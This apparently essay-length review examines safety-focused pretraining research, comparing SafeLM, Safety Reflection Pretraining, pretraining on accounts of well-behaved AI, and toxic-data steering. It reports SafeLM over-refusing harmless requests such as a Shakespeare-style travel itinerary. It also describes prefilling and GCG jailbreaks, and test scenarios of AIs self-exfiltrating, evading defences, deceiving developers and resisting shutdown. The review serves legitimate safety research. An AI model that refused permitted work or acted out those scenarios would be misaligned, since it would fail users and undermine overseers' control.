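To check for over-refusal, Maini and colleagues gave their models 300 harmless requests from PHTest, a collection of questions on controversial or dangerous-sounding subjects. GPT-4o-mini sorted the replies into helpful answers, unhelpful answers, partial refusals and full refusals. The safety-pretrained model gave more helpful answers than the standard one, but the team mentions a modest loss of helpfulness through over-refusal in the paper's introduction. The comparison also leaves out the SafeBeam version, which produced the headline result and for which over-refusal would be the bigger worry.

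Li and colleagues got less favourable results from SafeLM, the model that Maini and colleagues released. On 300 everyday requests, a judge model rated 88.7 percent of SafeLM's replies as helpful, against 93.7 percent for a standard model. On IFEval, which checks whether a model follows exact instructions such as avoiding commas, SafeLM scored 13 percent and the standard model scored 27 percent. SafeLM refused to write an itinerary for a trip to Japan in the style of Shakespeare, on the grounds that this would not be "culturally appropriate", and also refused to write an advertisement for nappies.

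These refusals look like what one would expect from a model trained on classroom scripts about sensitive subjects, but the two models also had different post-training, which may be the cause. Sam and colleagues found that introducing safety data earlier in pretraining, which also meant using more of it, made their models comply with more harmless requests. So the data probably doesn't cause over-refusal by itself, although the released model clearly over-refuses.

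### What near-zero scores mean for the argument

Post-training alone was nearly enough on this test, leaving the standard model at 1.6 percent. A developer has very little to gain from a better pretraining corpus if its users make plain requests and nobody will train the model further.

The team argues that the test misses what matters, because harmful behaviour remained under the refusals and mathematics training brought it out. This is convincing for the standard model, which rebounded to 38.8 percent. But by the same reasoning, the safety-pretrained model's rebound to 23 percent shows that it had underlying harmful behaviour too. Maini and colleagues call SafeLM "natively safe" on their project page, which seems too strong. Their results support the more modest claim that safety pretraining reduces how much harmful behaviour comes back.

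The ablation is also in tension with the claim that models absorb harmful text and can't unlearn it. If that were the problem, the model trained only on the safest text should have been the safest, since it had the least to unlearn, but it was the least safe. Training on rewritten pages, refusals and moral lessons is what improved safety. These teach a model how to treat harmful material, which is also what post-training does. The onion picture can still hold if good habits learned early also settle at the core. But that is a different argument from the one about unlearning, and it leaves open whether the lessons work because they come early or because there are so many of them.

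Li and colleagues ran a harder test that involved no further training. They compared SafeLM with a standard model of the same size that had also had safety post-training. Both had attack success rates near zero on plain requests, as in the original experiments. They then supplied the first 20 characters of a harmful reply and let each model continue, an attack known as prefilling. Prefilling skips the point at which a model would normally refuse, so SafeLM should have done better if its safety were deeply built in. SafeLM complied 60.9 percent of the time and the standard model 64.2 percent.

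Results were mixed for GCG, the algorithm that searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply. SafeLM complied less often with requests from AdvBench (23.6 against 35.7 percent) but slightly more often with those from another collection, DirectHarm4 (24.9 against 21.2 percent).

The comparison is not clean. SafeLM had about six times as much pretraining as the standard model, which may have made it more capable of harmful answers. The standard model's post-training included examples of recovering from a harmful start, which directly trained it to resist prefilling. Li and colleagues were also promoting a rival method, and they told their judge to count even vague signs of compliance. Still, a large built-in advantage should have shown up. The near-zero scores may therefore not have obscured much of an advantage against attacks on a finished model. The case for Maini and colleagues'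 data rests mainly on how the model behaves after further training.

### Safety Reflection Pretraining

Li and colleagues think that safety should start in pretraining, but they doubt that safe text is enough because, as in the heart drug example, a model can work out harmful answers from harmless facts. To test this, they built MedSafetyWorld, an artificial world with 10,000 invented drugs and 1,500 invented effects, some good and some bad. The training texts state which drugs cause which effects. In MedSafetyWorld, a question is harmful only if it asks which drug would cause a given bad effect. Asking what a drug does is always acceptable, even if the effect is terrible.

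Because the world is invented, the researchers can be certain they have removed every harmful statement, which is impossible with text from the web. They trained small models (135 million parameters) on different versions of the text, then tried prefilling the replies and, separately, fine-tuned the models on harmless questions.

A model trained without any statements of the harmful kind still answered 30.6 percent of the harmful questions under prefilling and 43.2 percent after the harmless fine-tuning. Having learned that a drug causes heart failure, it could name that drug when asked what causes heart failure. Rewriting the harmful statements with warnings gave higher rates, 43.0 and 62.0 percent. Removing every mention of a bad effect brought both rates close to zero, but this also removed information about side effects that patients need, and accuracy on legitimate questions fell from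 73.5 to 53.9 percent.

Li and colleagues introduced Safety Reflection Pretraining in June 2026. As described earlier, it inserts a verdict after each segment of text. Segments have up to about 100 words, and a small safety classifier, Qwen3Guard, provides the verdicts. Each verdict directly follows the text it judges, whereas the harmfulness tag may come before the dangerous part. In post-training, every reply opens with a verdict on the user's request and contains further verdicts throughout. The finished model therefore keeps checking its own writing during ordinary decoding, and it stops when it writes "Unsafe".

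In MedSafetyWorld, the method reduced the two rates to 7.6 and 2.2 percent and kept accuracy at 75.0 percent. For a test on real text, Li and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. They varied where the verdicts appeared, which makes this one of the more direct tests of whether pretraining adds anything to post-training. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that the models complied with under each attack.

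| Where the model met verdicts | Prefilling | GCG, DirectHarm4 | GCG, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 64.2 | 21.2 | 35.7 |
| Pretraining only | 65.5 | 22.4 | 60.2 |
| Post-training only | 17.7 | 4.9 | 7.4 |
| Both | 7.5 | 2.9 | 1.6 |

Verdicts in pretraining alone did not help, and under one attack the model did much worse than a model trained without any. This is probably because the later training on conversations without verdicts taught the model to stop writing them. Verdicts in post-training alone cut the prefilling rate by 46.5 points, and having them in both stages cut it by a further 10.2 points. With 330 prompts, the standard error of that last difference is about 2.6 points, so the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain it, though variation between single training runs might.

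This supports the view that early training helps, and shows how much the benefit depends on matching post-training. Part of the benefit seems to come from better judgement. The model that had practised in pretraining recognised 91 percent of unsafe replies, compared with 80 percent for the model that had practised only in post-training, but the first model also raised a few more false alarms. More frequent verdicts also helped. In a smaller model, the prefilling rate was 21 percent with a verdict every 100 words and 33 percent with one every 1,000.

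The model lost little usefulness. A judge rated 96.0 percent of its replies to everyday requests as helpful, slightly more than the standard model's 93.7 percent, and its general test scores fell by less than a point.

Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with models from 135 million to 4 billion parameters, and the models trained on verdicts in both pretraining and post-training were the safest at every size. However, the models trained on verdicts only in post-training improved quickly at judging text as their size increased. Including verdicts in pretraining might therefore help much less in a commercial model many times larger, which could learn to recognise harmful text from far fewer examples.

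The results after further training depend on who controls the model. Li and colleagues assume that a company lets customers fine-tune its model but runs the model itself. The company can add about 30 of its own post-training examples to the customer's data and make every reply begin with the marker that opens a verdict. Under these conditions, the model complied with none of the harmful requests after fine-tuning on mathematics and with 7 percent after fine-tuning on harmful examples. The model with verdicts only in post-training also stayed safe after fine-tuning on mathematics, so the early verdicts made a difference only against fine-tuning on harmful examples. A company with this much control could also run Qwen3Guard on every reply, which would be a good comparison because it needs fewer resources.

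When Li and colleagues removed those two measures, as anyone who downloads an open model can, the rates rose to 20.75 percent after training on mathematics and 79.5 percent after training on harmful examples. The model had stopped writing verdicts. Adding a short hint about the coming text to each verdict made prefilling almost useless, but the rate after training on mathematics was still 33.5 percent. The onion picture doesn't predict this, because a habit trained every hundred words or so through 100 billion tokens should lie near the core, yet training on school mathematics disrupted it.

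## The case for pretraining on accounts of well-behaved AI

Tice and colleagues change what a model learns about AI, whereas the methods described so far change what it learns about harmful subjects. A web corpus contains a lot of text in which AI goes wrong, from film plots about murderous computers to technical papers on how a future system might deceive its developers. When developers later tell a model trained on such text that it is an AI assistant, it may behave as AI does in that text.

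### Self-fulfilling misalignment

Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher who writes online as TurnTrout, popularized this hypothesis as "self-fulfilling misalignment". In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*, TurnTrout (2025) argued that training a powerful model on blog posts about how powerful models will probably have bad goals makes it more likely to adopt bad goals. The hypothesis builds on an older idea, which the pseudonymous writer janus set out in 2022, that a base model simulates the characters in its training text. However, Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* quotes Turner as calling the effect still "pretty hypothetical".

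Some readers of Turner's essay doubted that the effect would matter for long. One argued that an AI with superhuman abilities would discover deception whatever text its developers had removed. Turner replied that the essay was about a model's inclination to deceive, which text saying that AI deceives might create. A model can represent the fact that deception exists without having that inclination. Daniel Kokotajlo, who has written widely read warnings about misaligned AI, asked Turner to make clear that people should keep discussing the danger. Turner agreed, and added that self-censorship would hardly change a corpus of trillions of tokens.

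The hypothesis is a claim about the alignment prior, which Tice and colleagues treat as a probability distribution:

alignment prior = p(behaviour | persona, situation)

A toy calculation shows how new pretraining text could shift the distribution of characters a model plays. Suppose a base model has learned two AI characters, a loyal one that takes the misaligned action 5 percent of the time and a treacherous one that takes it 85 percent of the time. If the prompt "You are an AI assistant" produces each with equal probability, the model misbehaves at a rate of 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 85 = 45 percent. If text about loyal AI raises the loyal character's share to 95 percent, the rate falls to 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 85 = 9 percent. Tice and colleagues measured rates of 45 and 9 percent in their base models, though nobody has shown that the models contain two such characters. In the toy example, the treacherous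 character becomes rarer but remains in the model, and later training could make it common again.

Developers could also teach the same lesson through chats in post-training. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) gives a reason to prefer documents: training on instructions strongly shapes how a model behaves in familiar situations, but the behaviour may not carry over to unfamiliar ones. Developers can't write a chat for every situation where an AI might be tempted to misbehave, so a general expectation about how AI behaves would be more useful, if documents can create one.

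### Filtering and adding text

Tice and colleagues trained four main models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on 500 billion tokens of web text followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. They left the text unchanged for the standard model and removed almost all text about AI for the filtered model. For the other two, they added synthetic documents to the standard text, making up about 1 percent of all tokens. These documents depicted AI systems misbehaving for one model and behaving well for the other.

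The filter removes documents that contain certain terms. Some terms, such as "OpenAI" and "large language models", are enough by themselves. Others count only in combination, as when "robot" appears in the same document as "kills" or "dangerous". The team tuned the list on 529 documents it had labelled by hand. It aimed to catch all 230 that discussed misaligned AI or showed some other non-human intelligence in conflict with people, and it accepted many false positives to do so. For instance, the filter removed a sober report on a public meeting about the ethics of military AI. Because the filter removed positive and neutral accounts of AI as well as negative ones, the filtered model's score doesn't isolate the effect of the negative ones.

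The synthetic documents were based on 2,671 of the test questions, which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had written from 136 blog posts, essays, podcast transcripts and other texts about AI risk. Other language models then received each question, along with the action the AI took and the one it rejected. They had to write a document, such as a news article or a textbook chapter, explaining why the AI acted as it did and would not do the alternative, without copying the wording of either option. For the question about an AI that designs its successor, one document is a textbook chapter in which the AI passes on its developers' goals, and its counterpart is a chapter in which the AI secretly passes on its own.

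The team paid about $500 for a billion tokens of documents, which is little compared with the roughly $35,000 cost of a full training run.

The table shows the percentage of misaligned choices. "Matched" questions have corresponding documents, and the 1,503 "held-out" questions do not. The post-trained models had a system prompt (a standing instruction before the conversation) telling them to be helpful, honest and harmless.

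| Pretraining data | Base model, matched | Base model, held-out | After post-training, matched | After post-training, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 44.7 | 39.6 | 33.5 | 31.3 |
| AI text filtered out | 30.9 | 21.7 | 27.7 | 23.1 |
| Bad accounts of AI added | 50.8 | 40.1 | 20.9 | 14.5 |
| Good accounts of AI added | 9.2 | 5.9 | 9.3 | 7.1 |
| Filtered, then good accounts added | 4.2 | 4.0 | 7.3 | 5.9 |

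Among the base models, the filtered one did better than the standard one, as expected under self-fulfilling misalignment. The more direct test, adding accounts of badly behaved AI throughout pretraining, gave a weaker result. These accounts raised the misaligned rate by 6 points on the matched questions and by less than 1 point on the held-out ones. The same kind of documents did much more harm when the team added them only late in training. Perhaps the web already contains so much about treacherous AI that another 1 percent, spread over the whole of pretraining, changes little.

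Adding good accounts lowered the matched rate by 35.5 points, and filtering lowered it by 13.8. Doing both gave the lowest rates, but after post-training, filtering lowered the rate by only 2 points in the model trained on good accounts. Tice and colleagues conclude that developers should add good accounts and needn't filter. They point out that their good accounts often show an AI considering the misaligned action and rejecting it, whereas the filtered model was trained on hardly any examples of AI in high-stakes situations. Maini and colleagues' results with harmful text support the same conclusion.

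### What remained after post-training

On the matched questions, the gap between the standard model and the one trained on good accounts shrank from 35.5 to 24.2 points during post-training, so 68 percent of it remained. On the held-out questions, it shrank from 33.7 to 24.2 points, and 72 percent remained. These shares depend on the system prompt. On the matched questions, 61 percent of the gap remained with no system prompt, and 81 percent remained with "You are an AI assistant", which is closest to what the base models had in their prompts.

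Because the post-training was identical, this is more direct evidence for safety-focused pretraining than anything in the previous section. But that post-training had little effect on the standard model, lowering its rate only from 45 percent to 41 with the plain AI assistant prompt. The safety examples, which the team borrowed from Olmo 3, mostly teach a model to handle toxic or dangerous requests, while the test questions are about deceiving developers, seeking power and avoiding shutdown. A developer who cared about those things would presumably post-train on them too, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the gap would remain.

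Tice and colleagues use the same mismatch to explain why the model with good accounts got slightly worse during post-training. Its matched rate rose from 9 percent to between 12 and 14 percent, except under the prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, where it hardly changed. The mismatch is a fair explanation of why post-training didn't help this model, but it's less clear why it would make the model worse, since the same examples lowered the standard model's rate. The two million post-training conversations, mostly about other things, may have weakened what the documents taught.

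The team also tested ordinary chat models of about the same size on its questions. Under the prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, Olmo 2 chose the misaligned action on 7.7 percent of the matched questions and Olmo 3 on 13.3 percent, both close to the 9.3 percent of the model with good accounts. The Olmo models are much stronger, averaging 64 and 66 percent on general tests compared with 45 percent for that model, and Olmo 3 had more than ten times as much pretraining. The comparison therefore can't show that post-training produced their low rates, but it suggests that the standard model's 34 percent is a poor guide to what ordinary training achieves, and that the documents could help a better model much less.

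The result that fits the hypothesis least well comes from the model trained on accounts of badly behaved AI. After post-training, it chose the misaligned action 20.9 percent of the time, well below the standard model's 33.5 percent. If such accounts make models behave badly, it should have chosen that action most often of the four models. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour makes the behaviour easier for post-training to target, and Li, Chen and colleagues hold the same view about toxic text.

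Good accounts may help partly because they expose the model to the subject. Both sets of documents contain millions of passages in which an AI faces a dilemma and the author explains both options. Either set might help a small model understand the questions well enough for ordinary post-training to push it towards the decent answer. If so, the model trained on bad accounts is a rough control for exposure to the subject. It beat the standard model by 12.6 points on the matched questions and 16.8 on the held-out questions, while the model trained on good accounts beat the standard model by 24.2 on both. That would leave 11.6 and 7.4 points for the good behaviour itself. This split is only a guess, because it compares single runs and because bad accounts that came late in training left the model worse than the standard one even after post-training, but it is a reason not to credit the whole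 gap to the good behaviour.

### The cost in general ability

Including accounts of well-behaved AI throughout training lowered the average score on seven general tests by 4 points, and documents added late lowered it by 2. Tice and colleagues consider this drop small enough to recommend that developers "pretrain for alignment as well as capabilities".

Some individual scores changed more than the average. Knowledge and instruction-following scores barely moved, but the score on PIQA, a test of physical common sense with two options per question, fell from 66 to 55 percent, not far above chance. School science fell from 85 to 74 percent. The good accounts probably didn't cause these drops, because the model that had both filtering and good accounts kept its 66 percent on PIQA and lost 11 points on school mathematics instead. Tice and colleagues mention two likely causes. The developers of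 the web corpus had tuned it for several of these tests, so almost any addition might lower the scores, and the order of the documents also differed between runs.

### How close the documents are to the questions

The aligned documents total about 5.5 billion tokens, or roughly 2 million for each matched question. Each document's scenario comes from the question and its outcome from the correct answer, so for the matched questions, training on these documents is close to training on the test.

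The held-out questions rule out simple memorisation, but they resemble the matched ones in substance as well as style. In one matched question, an AI finds a vulnerability that would let it copy itself to an outside server. In a held-out one, an AI finds a way through several layers of safety defences. In both, the right answer is to report the problem to humans and the wrong answer is to exploit it. A model that had learned only that AI systems in such stories report problems to their overseers would do well on both sets.

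The wording of the options may also help the model choose the aligned one. Many of the published aligned options end with a concession, such as "even though this may delay deployment", while many of the misaligned ones end with an excuse that begins with "since". A model trained on millions of documents about an AI that accepts some disadvantage to itself might well choose the option that mentions a disadvantage.

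A test with different documents makes the closeness look more important. The team added fiction to filtered models' midtraining data. One collection had 5,219 instances of classic stories rewritten to include a good AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a happy and steadfast AI companion. Another had 28,872 new stories about a virtuous being named with a special token, so that the model could later take on that role. Neither collection came close to matching the results of the scenario documents, even though the rewritten classics supplied more tokens. If the scenario documents worked by giving models a general impression of AI as good, the classics should have helped more than they did.

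When Tice and colleagues posted a draft in December 2025 and invited criticism, one commenter guessed that much of the effect came from the documents resembling the questions. They replied that the stories were much less dense, with perhaps a twentieth as much direct description of how the good character behaves. In the finished paper they are less sure, and accept that the resemblance "may be the primary driver" of the difference. Either density or resemblance could explain the data. A fair test would train a model on dense documents about AI behaving well in everyday work, then ask it the same high-stakes questions.

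Personality tests offer a little indirect evidence. Tice and colleagues gave the models some 8,000 multiple-choice questions on traits such as psychopathy, including one about whether to destroy a rival's business in revenge. The base model pretrained on accounts of well-behaved AI scored lower than the standard one on psychopathy and Machiavellianism, although those accounts were about neither trait. Post-training removed most of that difference. Ordinary traits such as extraversion hardly changed, so the accounts seem to have taught something fairly narrow.

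### What a choice between two options can show

The team checked its questions on GPT-5.2, a far stronger model from OpenAI. It chose the misaligned option less than 1 percent of the time when asked to be helpful, honest and harmless, and 99 percent of the time when asked what a misaligned AI would choose. So all but a few of the questions have clear answers. In one of the doubtful cases, the option labeled misaligned is to follow an instruction to keep the system prompt confidential, which many developers would want.

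The same check shows that a capable model can easily get a perfect score even if its answers don't reflect its dispositions. GPT-5.2 could give either set of answers on demand, so a low score doesn't show what a model would do without a list of options. A small model is less likely than GPT-5.2 to be faking its answers, so they are somewhat more informative about the alignment prior, though not necessarily about its conduct.

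Small changes in wording can also affect the results. In the draft, a filtered model with accounts of well-behaved AI added in midtraining chose the misaligned option 24 percent of the time after post-training. In the finished paper, a model with a similar recipe did so 13 percent of the time. Without a system prompt, the model given accounts of badly behaved AI did worse than the standard model in the draft (60 against 46 percent) but better in the paper (27 against 35 percent). When a reader asked why, the researchers said that the paper's version had the documents throughout pretraining, and that they had adjusted the prompts to reduce the models' tendency to favour options in a particular position.

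### One run for each condition

Seed noise is unlikely to explain the main result, because the effect is large and also held across related models. Besides the model in the table, the team trained several others on accounts of well-behaved AI, varying when it introduced the documents and whether it filtered the rest of the data. After post-training, all six chose the misaligned action between 7 and 14 percent of the time when prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless. Some share a pretraining run, so they aren't independent repetitions, but a single lucky seed is very unlikely to have produced all six results.

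The smaller differences deserve much less confidence. Filtering alone lowered the rate of misaligned choices by 6 points after post-training, and accounts of badly behaved AI raised it by 6 points in the base model. But the rate for the model trained on those accounts also dropped substantially in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, and the authors can't explain why, since the share of bad documents in its training data had stayed the same. If the rate can change that much for no known reason, a 6-point gap between two single runs is weak evidence.

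### Other objections to the draft

The commenter who had raised the similarity between documents and questions also proposed training a standard model on the same documents after pretraining, to see whether the effect lasts just as well. They thought the chance of that was about even. The researchers were keen to try it, but gave a practical reason for putting the documents in early. Further training tends to weaken earlier skills, so developers want to keep the last steps for the abilities they care about most. The finished paper includes a similar experiment, in which documents added only at the end of pretraining worked almost as well as documents added throughout.

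Another commenter objected that filtering removes most of the text from which a model can learn which AI actions people consider bad. Without that context, a model might stumble on a way to cheat during reinforcement learning, get a reward for it, and draw the wrong lesson about what kind of system it is. The authors said they didn't expect to recommend filtering either, since a model ignorant of misalignment would be of little use for safety research or for advising policymakers on the risks. Filtering added little in their later results, which made this position easy to hold.

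A more basic criticism was that the method treats the wrong disease. On this view, the serious danger has nothing to do with stories. A capable system with almost any goal would do better with more power, so it would seek power even if it had trained on nothing but accounts of loyal machines, and good documents would only hide the early signs. The authors accepted that this is a separate and very large risk. They argued that their method could still help researchers to study it: if a model seeks power after they have removed every power-hungry AI from its corpus, it probably isn't copying a character. They also thought that a good starting point might buy time before a model discovers worse strategies in post-training. The first argument seems right to me only for filtered corpora, 

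since the recipe that the team recommends leaves the villains in the text. The second is a hope, and a model with 6.9 billion parameters is too weak to test it.

One reader worried that this method could make faults in post-training harder to notice. Today's models turn cartoonishly bad rather easily, so a small fault often affects their behaviour everywhere, and developers can notice it. A model with a strong expectation of being good might pick up the same fault but show it only in rare situations. The reader still thought the method could be worth this risk. Such faults still seem to be noticeable at the scale Tice and colleagues tested. When they fine-tuned their models on harmful advice, the one pretrained on accounts of well-behaved AI became broadly misaligned like the rest.

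## The case for keeping harmful text in the corpus

Li, Chen and colleagues (a different group from the one behind Safety Reflection Pretraining) agree with Maini and colleagues that post-training doesn't remove what a model learned in pretraining, but they draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that if a model will keep its knowledge of toxic language anyway, developers should make that knowledge clearer, because a model that represents toxicity well is easier to steer away from it. They also think a model trained only on polite text may produce offensive language without recognising it, as people often do.

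For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre and colleagues (2023) pretrained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters. They found that toxicity filters made models less likely to produce toxic text, but also made them worse at recognising it and lowered their scores on standard tests. On that evidence, developers have to trade ability for lower toxicity. Li and colleagues claim that post-training removes much of this trade-off, because a model pretrained on more toxic text can end up less toxic after post-training than one pretrained on filtered text.

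Developers have been slow to return 4chan text to their training data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), for example, describes a model whose developer removed harmful and sexually explicit material from the corpus and also did safety post-training.

### Concepts as directions

A language model turns each token it processes into a long list of numbers called activations. A concept has a linear representation if the model stores it along one direction in the space of these lists, so that activations further along the direction mean more of the concept. For toxicity, multiplying each activation by the matching number in the direction and adding the products gives a reading of how toxic a passage is. Activation steering changes what the model writes by subtracting a fixed amount of that same direction from the activations while the model runs.

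Suppose a model has only two activations and stores toxicity along (1, 0). A rude joke produces the activations (3, 1), so its toxicity reading is 3 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 3. Subtracting two units along the toxicity direction leaves (1, 1) and lowers the reading to 1. But if the model stores informality along (0.8, 0.6), the informality reading also falls, from 3.0 to 1.4, and the model becomes more formal as well as less toxic. If informality lay along (0.2, 0.98) instead, the same subtraction would lower its reading by only 0.4.

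Some overlap is unavoidable, because a model represents more concepts than it has activations to store them in. Researchers call this superposition. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a concept as its largest overlap with any other:

entanglement of concept i = max over j ≠ i of |vᵢ · vⱼ|

Here v is a concept's direction, scaled to length 1. In the example, the entanglement of toxicity is 0.8 in the first case and 0.2 in the second. For any arrangement of N concepts in M dimensions, the largest overlap is at least √((N − M)/((N − 1)M)).

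The team's toy experiment used a model with four activations per token. The model learned sequences from three artificial processes, each producing four distinct sequences, so it had to fit 12 features into four dimensions. With these numbers, the formula gives a largest overlap of at least 0.43. The team varied how much rarer one process was than the others and trained ten models at each setting. When the process was rare, its features were more entangled than the rest. As the process's share of the data grew, the entanglement of its features fell towards the level of the others, around 0.8.

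This result supports the idea that filtering leaves a model with a muddled concept of toxicity. But it shows a rare concept catching up with common ones, and gives no reason to think that adding more and more toxic text keeps helping. The model also has limited space to represent concepts, so giving one concept more room can push others closer together.

Some independent evidence supports the geometry. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo and colleagues (2025) linked the quality of a model's linear representations of facts, such as which city is the capital of which country, to how often the terms appeared in pretraining. They could also estimate those frequencies from the representations of a model trained on a different corpus. However, toxicity is a much vaguer concept than a capital city. *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language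 Models During Pretraining?* (2025) reports that models become steerable gradually, and at different points for different concepts, so a result for toxicity may not carry over to deception.

### The experiment with 4chan

For the main experiment, Li and colleagues trained Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on a mix of C4 and 4chan posts. C4 is a collection of web pages with most offensive text removed. The researchers kept the amount of C4 at about 20 billion tokens and raised the proportion of 4chan from 0 to 25 percent in steps of 5. They trained two models with different seeds at each proportion, which is more than most pretraining studies do.

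To test how well the models represented toxicity, the team trained a linear classifier on the activations of each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens. The classifier had to tell toxic ToxiGen statements from harmless ones. Average accuracy was only about one percentage point higher with 25 percent 4chan data than with none. The number of very accurate heads grew more noticeably, which matters because the team steers only the 30 best heads.

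Toxicity scores run from 0 to 100, and lower is better. The last two columns give the loss on ordinary web text, which rises when steering or training damages the model's general ability to predict language.

| Treatment | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, clean | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
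| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

The base model trained on 4chan data was clearly more toxic than the clean model, but it became the less toxic of the two under every treatment. With steering, toxicity was lowest when 4chan made up 10 percent of the training data. It rose at higher proportions but stayed below the clean model's. With DPO, 10 and 15 percent worked about equally well.

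The steering results overstate the 4chan model's advantage, because steering damages that model more. At the strong setting, its loss rises by 0.61, against 0.28 for the clean model. The typical probability it gives to the correct next token falls from about 7 to 4 percent, while the clean model's falls from about 7 to 6 percent. It is fairer to compare medium steering of the 4chan model with strong steering of the clean one, since these settings leave them with similar losses (2.85 and 2.88). The 4chan model is then still far less toxic on ToxiGen, at 8.2 against 19.8, but slightly worse on RealToxicityPrompts, at 14.3 against 13.3. The team fitted its classifiers to ToxiGen statements, which may be why steering works better on that test. With weak steering, the 4chan model keeps its advantage on both tests and its loss barely rises.

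The DPO results are the best evidence for the argument, since DPO is a normal part of post-training and hardly affected the loss. It lowered the clean model's toxicity score on RealToxicityPrompts by only 1.5 points and the 4chan model's by 33, so the clean model went from scoring 15 points better to 17 points worse. The effect is surprisingly large, because the preference pairs came from UltraFeedback, a general collection that isn't aimed at toxicity. In the experiments of Lu and colleagues, however, DPO on UltraFeedback made models refuse fewer harmful requests. A model can evidently write less toxic text while complying with more harmful requests, so these results shouldn't be read as showing that 4chan data makes a model safer in general.

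In their one test of harmful compliance, Li and colleagues used GCG to attack the models with 200 requests from AdvBench. Without steering, the attack succeeded 80 percent of the time on the clean model and 82 percent on the 4chan model. With strong steering, the rates fell to 46 and 38.5 percent. This is weak evidence, because the 7.5-point difference has a standard error of about 5 points and strong steering had damaged the 4chan model more.

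Before steering, adding 4chan data did little harm to general ability. With the total number of tokens held constant, MMLU scores went from 31.2 percent with no 4chan data to 32.1 percent when it made up 10 percent of the corpus and 32.8 percent when it made up 20 percent. Random guessing would score 25 percent, so the test isn't very informative for models this weak.

### When the ranking of corpora should reverse

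A finished model's toxicity is its base model's toxicity minus whatever post-training removes. Filtering the corpus makes the base model less toxic, but if it reduces the amount post-training removes by more, the finished model ends up more toxic than one trained on unfiltered text. A developer who chose a corpus by testing base models would then choose the wrong one. Before post-training, the 4chan model scored 8 points worse on ToxiGen and 15 points worse on RealToxicityPrompts, so post-training had to remove that much more toxicity for it to catch up.

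Without post-training, nothing offsets the harm from keeping unsafe data. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) describes very small models trained on a corpus in which 3.4 percent of sentences were toxic. Deleting those sentences reduced bias, but deleting the same number of harmless sentences did not. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in image generators with no safety training. As the share of unsafe training images rose from 0 to 9.6 percent, the share of unsafe outputs rose from 16.6 to 26.4 percent. Almost all the unsafe outputs came from prompts written to elicit them.

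The reversal should be small or absent when post-training is weak. After supervised fine-tuning, the 4chan model was only about 2 points ahead, a difference too small to mean much with two seeds. The reversal also depends on the post-training staying in place. Anyone who downloads an open model can switch off steering, which leaves a model more toxic than the filtered one. Li and colleagues also didn't test whether further fine-tuning would bring back the extra toxicity.

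The experiment doesn't compare filtering with standard pretraining, because C4 had already been filtered and no ordinary corpus is one-tenth 4chan. The 5 percent mix is closer to a normal corpus, and the model trained on it scored 33.9 on ToxiGen and 19.9 on RealToxicityPrompts after DPO, still much better than the clean model.

*IF-GUIDE* (2025) appears to count against keeping harmful text. Its method finds the tokens in a corpus that contribute most to toxic output and suppresses their influence during training. In the best cases, this cut toxicity to a tenth of an untreated model's level and a third of the level left by methods such as DPO. But DPO also did very little for the clean model in the 4chan experiment. A fair test would compare suppression with DPO applied to a model trained on a toxic corpus.

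### Harmful behaviour and harmful knowledge

The argument so far concerns nasty tone, which almost any model can produce. Instructions for making a pathogen more infectious are different, because a model needs precise information to write them. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) propose this distinction in *Deep Ignorance* to explain why filtering out dangerous biology worked for them when others had found that filtering toxic text could backfire. They call toxicity and willingness to help with harmful requests propensities, which don't depend on particular facts. Precise technical knowledge comes from a small set of documents, so if a developer removes them, the model has no such knowledge to recover.

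O'Brien and colleagues tested the propensity half of this idea on two models from Maini and colleagues, one with standard pretraining and one pretrained on a corpus filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly harder to corrupt by fine-tuning, and it was substantially easier to corrupt with few-shot prompts, which show the model several examples of an assistant complying before the real request. This fits the view that a model trained without harmful text is less able to resist, but the evidence comes from two small models and one kind of attack.

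The distinction seems right to me as a rough guide, but knowledge is harder to remove than it suggests. In MedSafetyWorld, models worked out harmful answers even from harmless statements. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes filtering as promising for dangerous capabilities but notes that whether a document is harmful often depends on context.

Even for knowledge, one might worry that a model can't refuse questions about a subject it has never encountered. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed either whole medical documents or individual medical tokens from the corpora of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, then trained the largest models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones.

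The model trained with whole documents filtered out was poor at refusing only medical questions, and refused ordinary ones almost as often. The model trained with individual tokens filtered out refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing ordinary ones notably more often. Rathi and Radford suggest that it only had to detect unfamiliar words. That would not work for toxicity, because the words in an insult also appear in harmless sentences, and a model must have seen them used as insults to distinguish the two uses.

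The filtered models could distinguish medicine from other subjects, but they had trouble distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. A developer who wants a model to explain vaccines but refuse to discuss enhancing viruses would need it to make finer distinctions.

### Raw text or text with context

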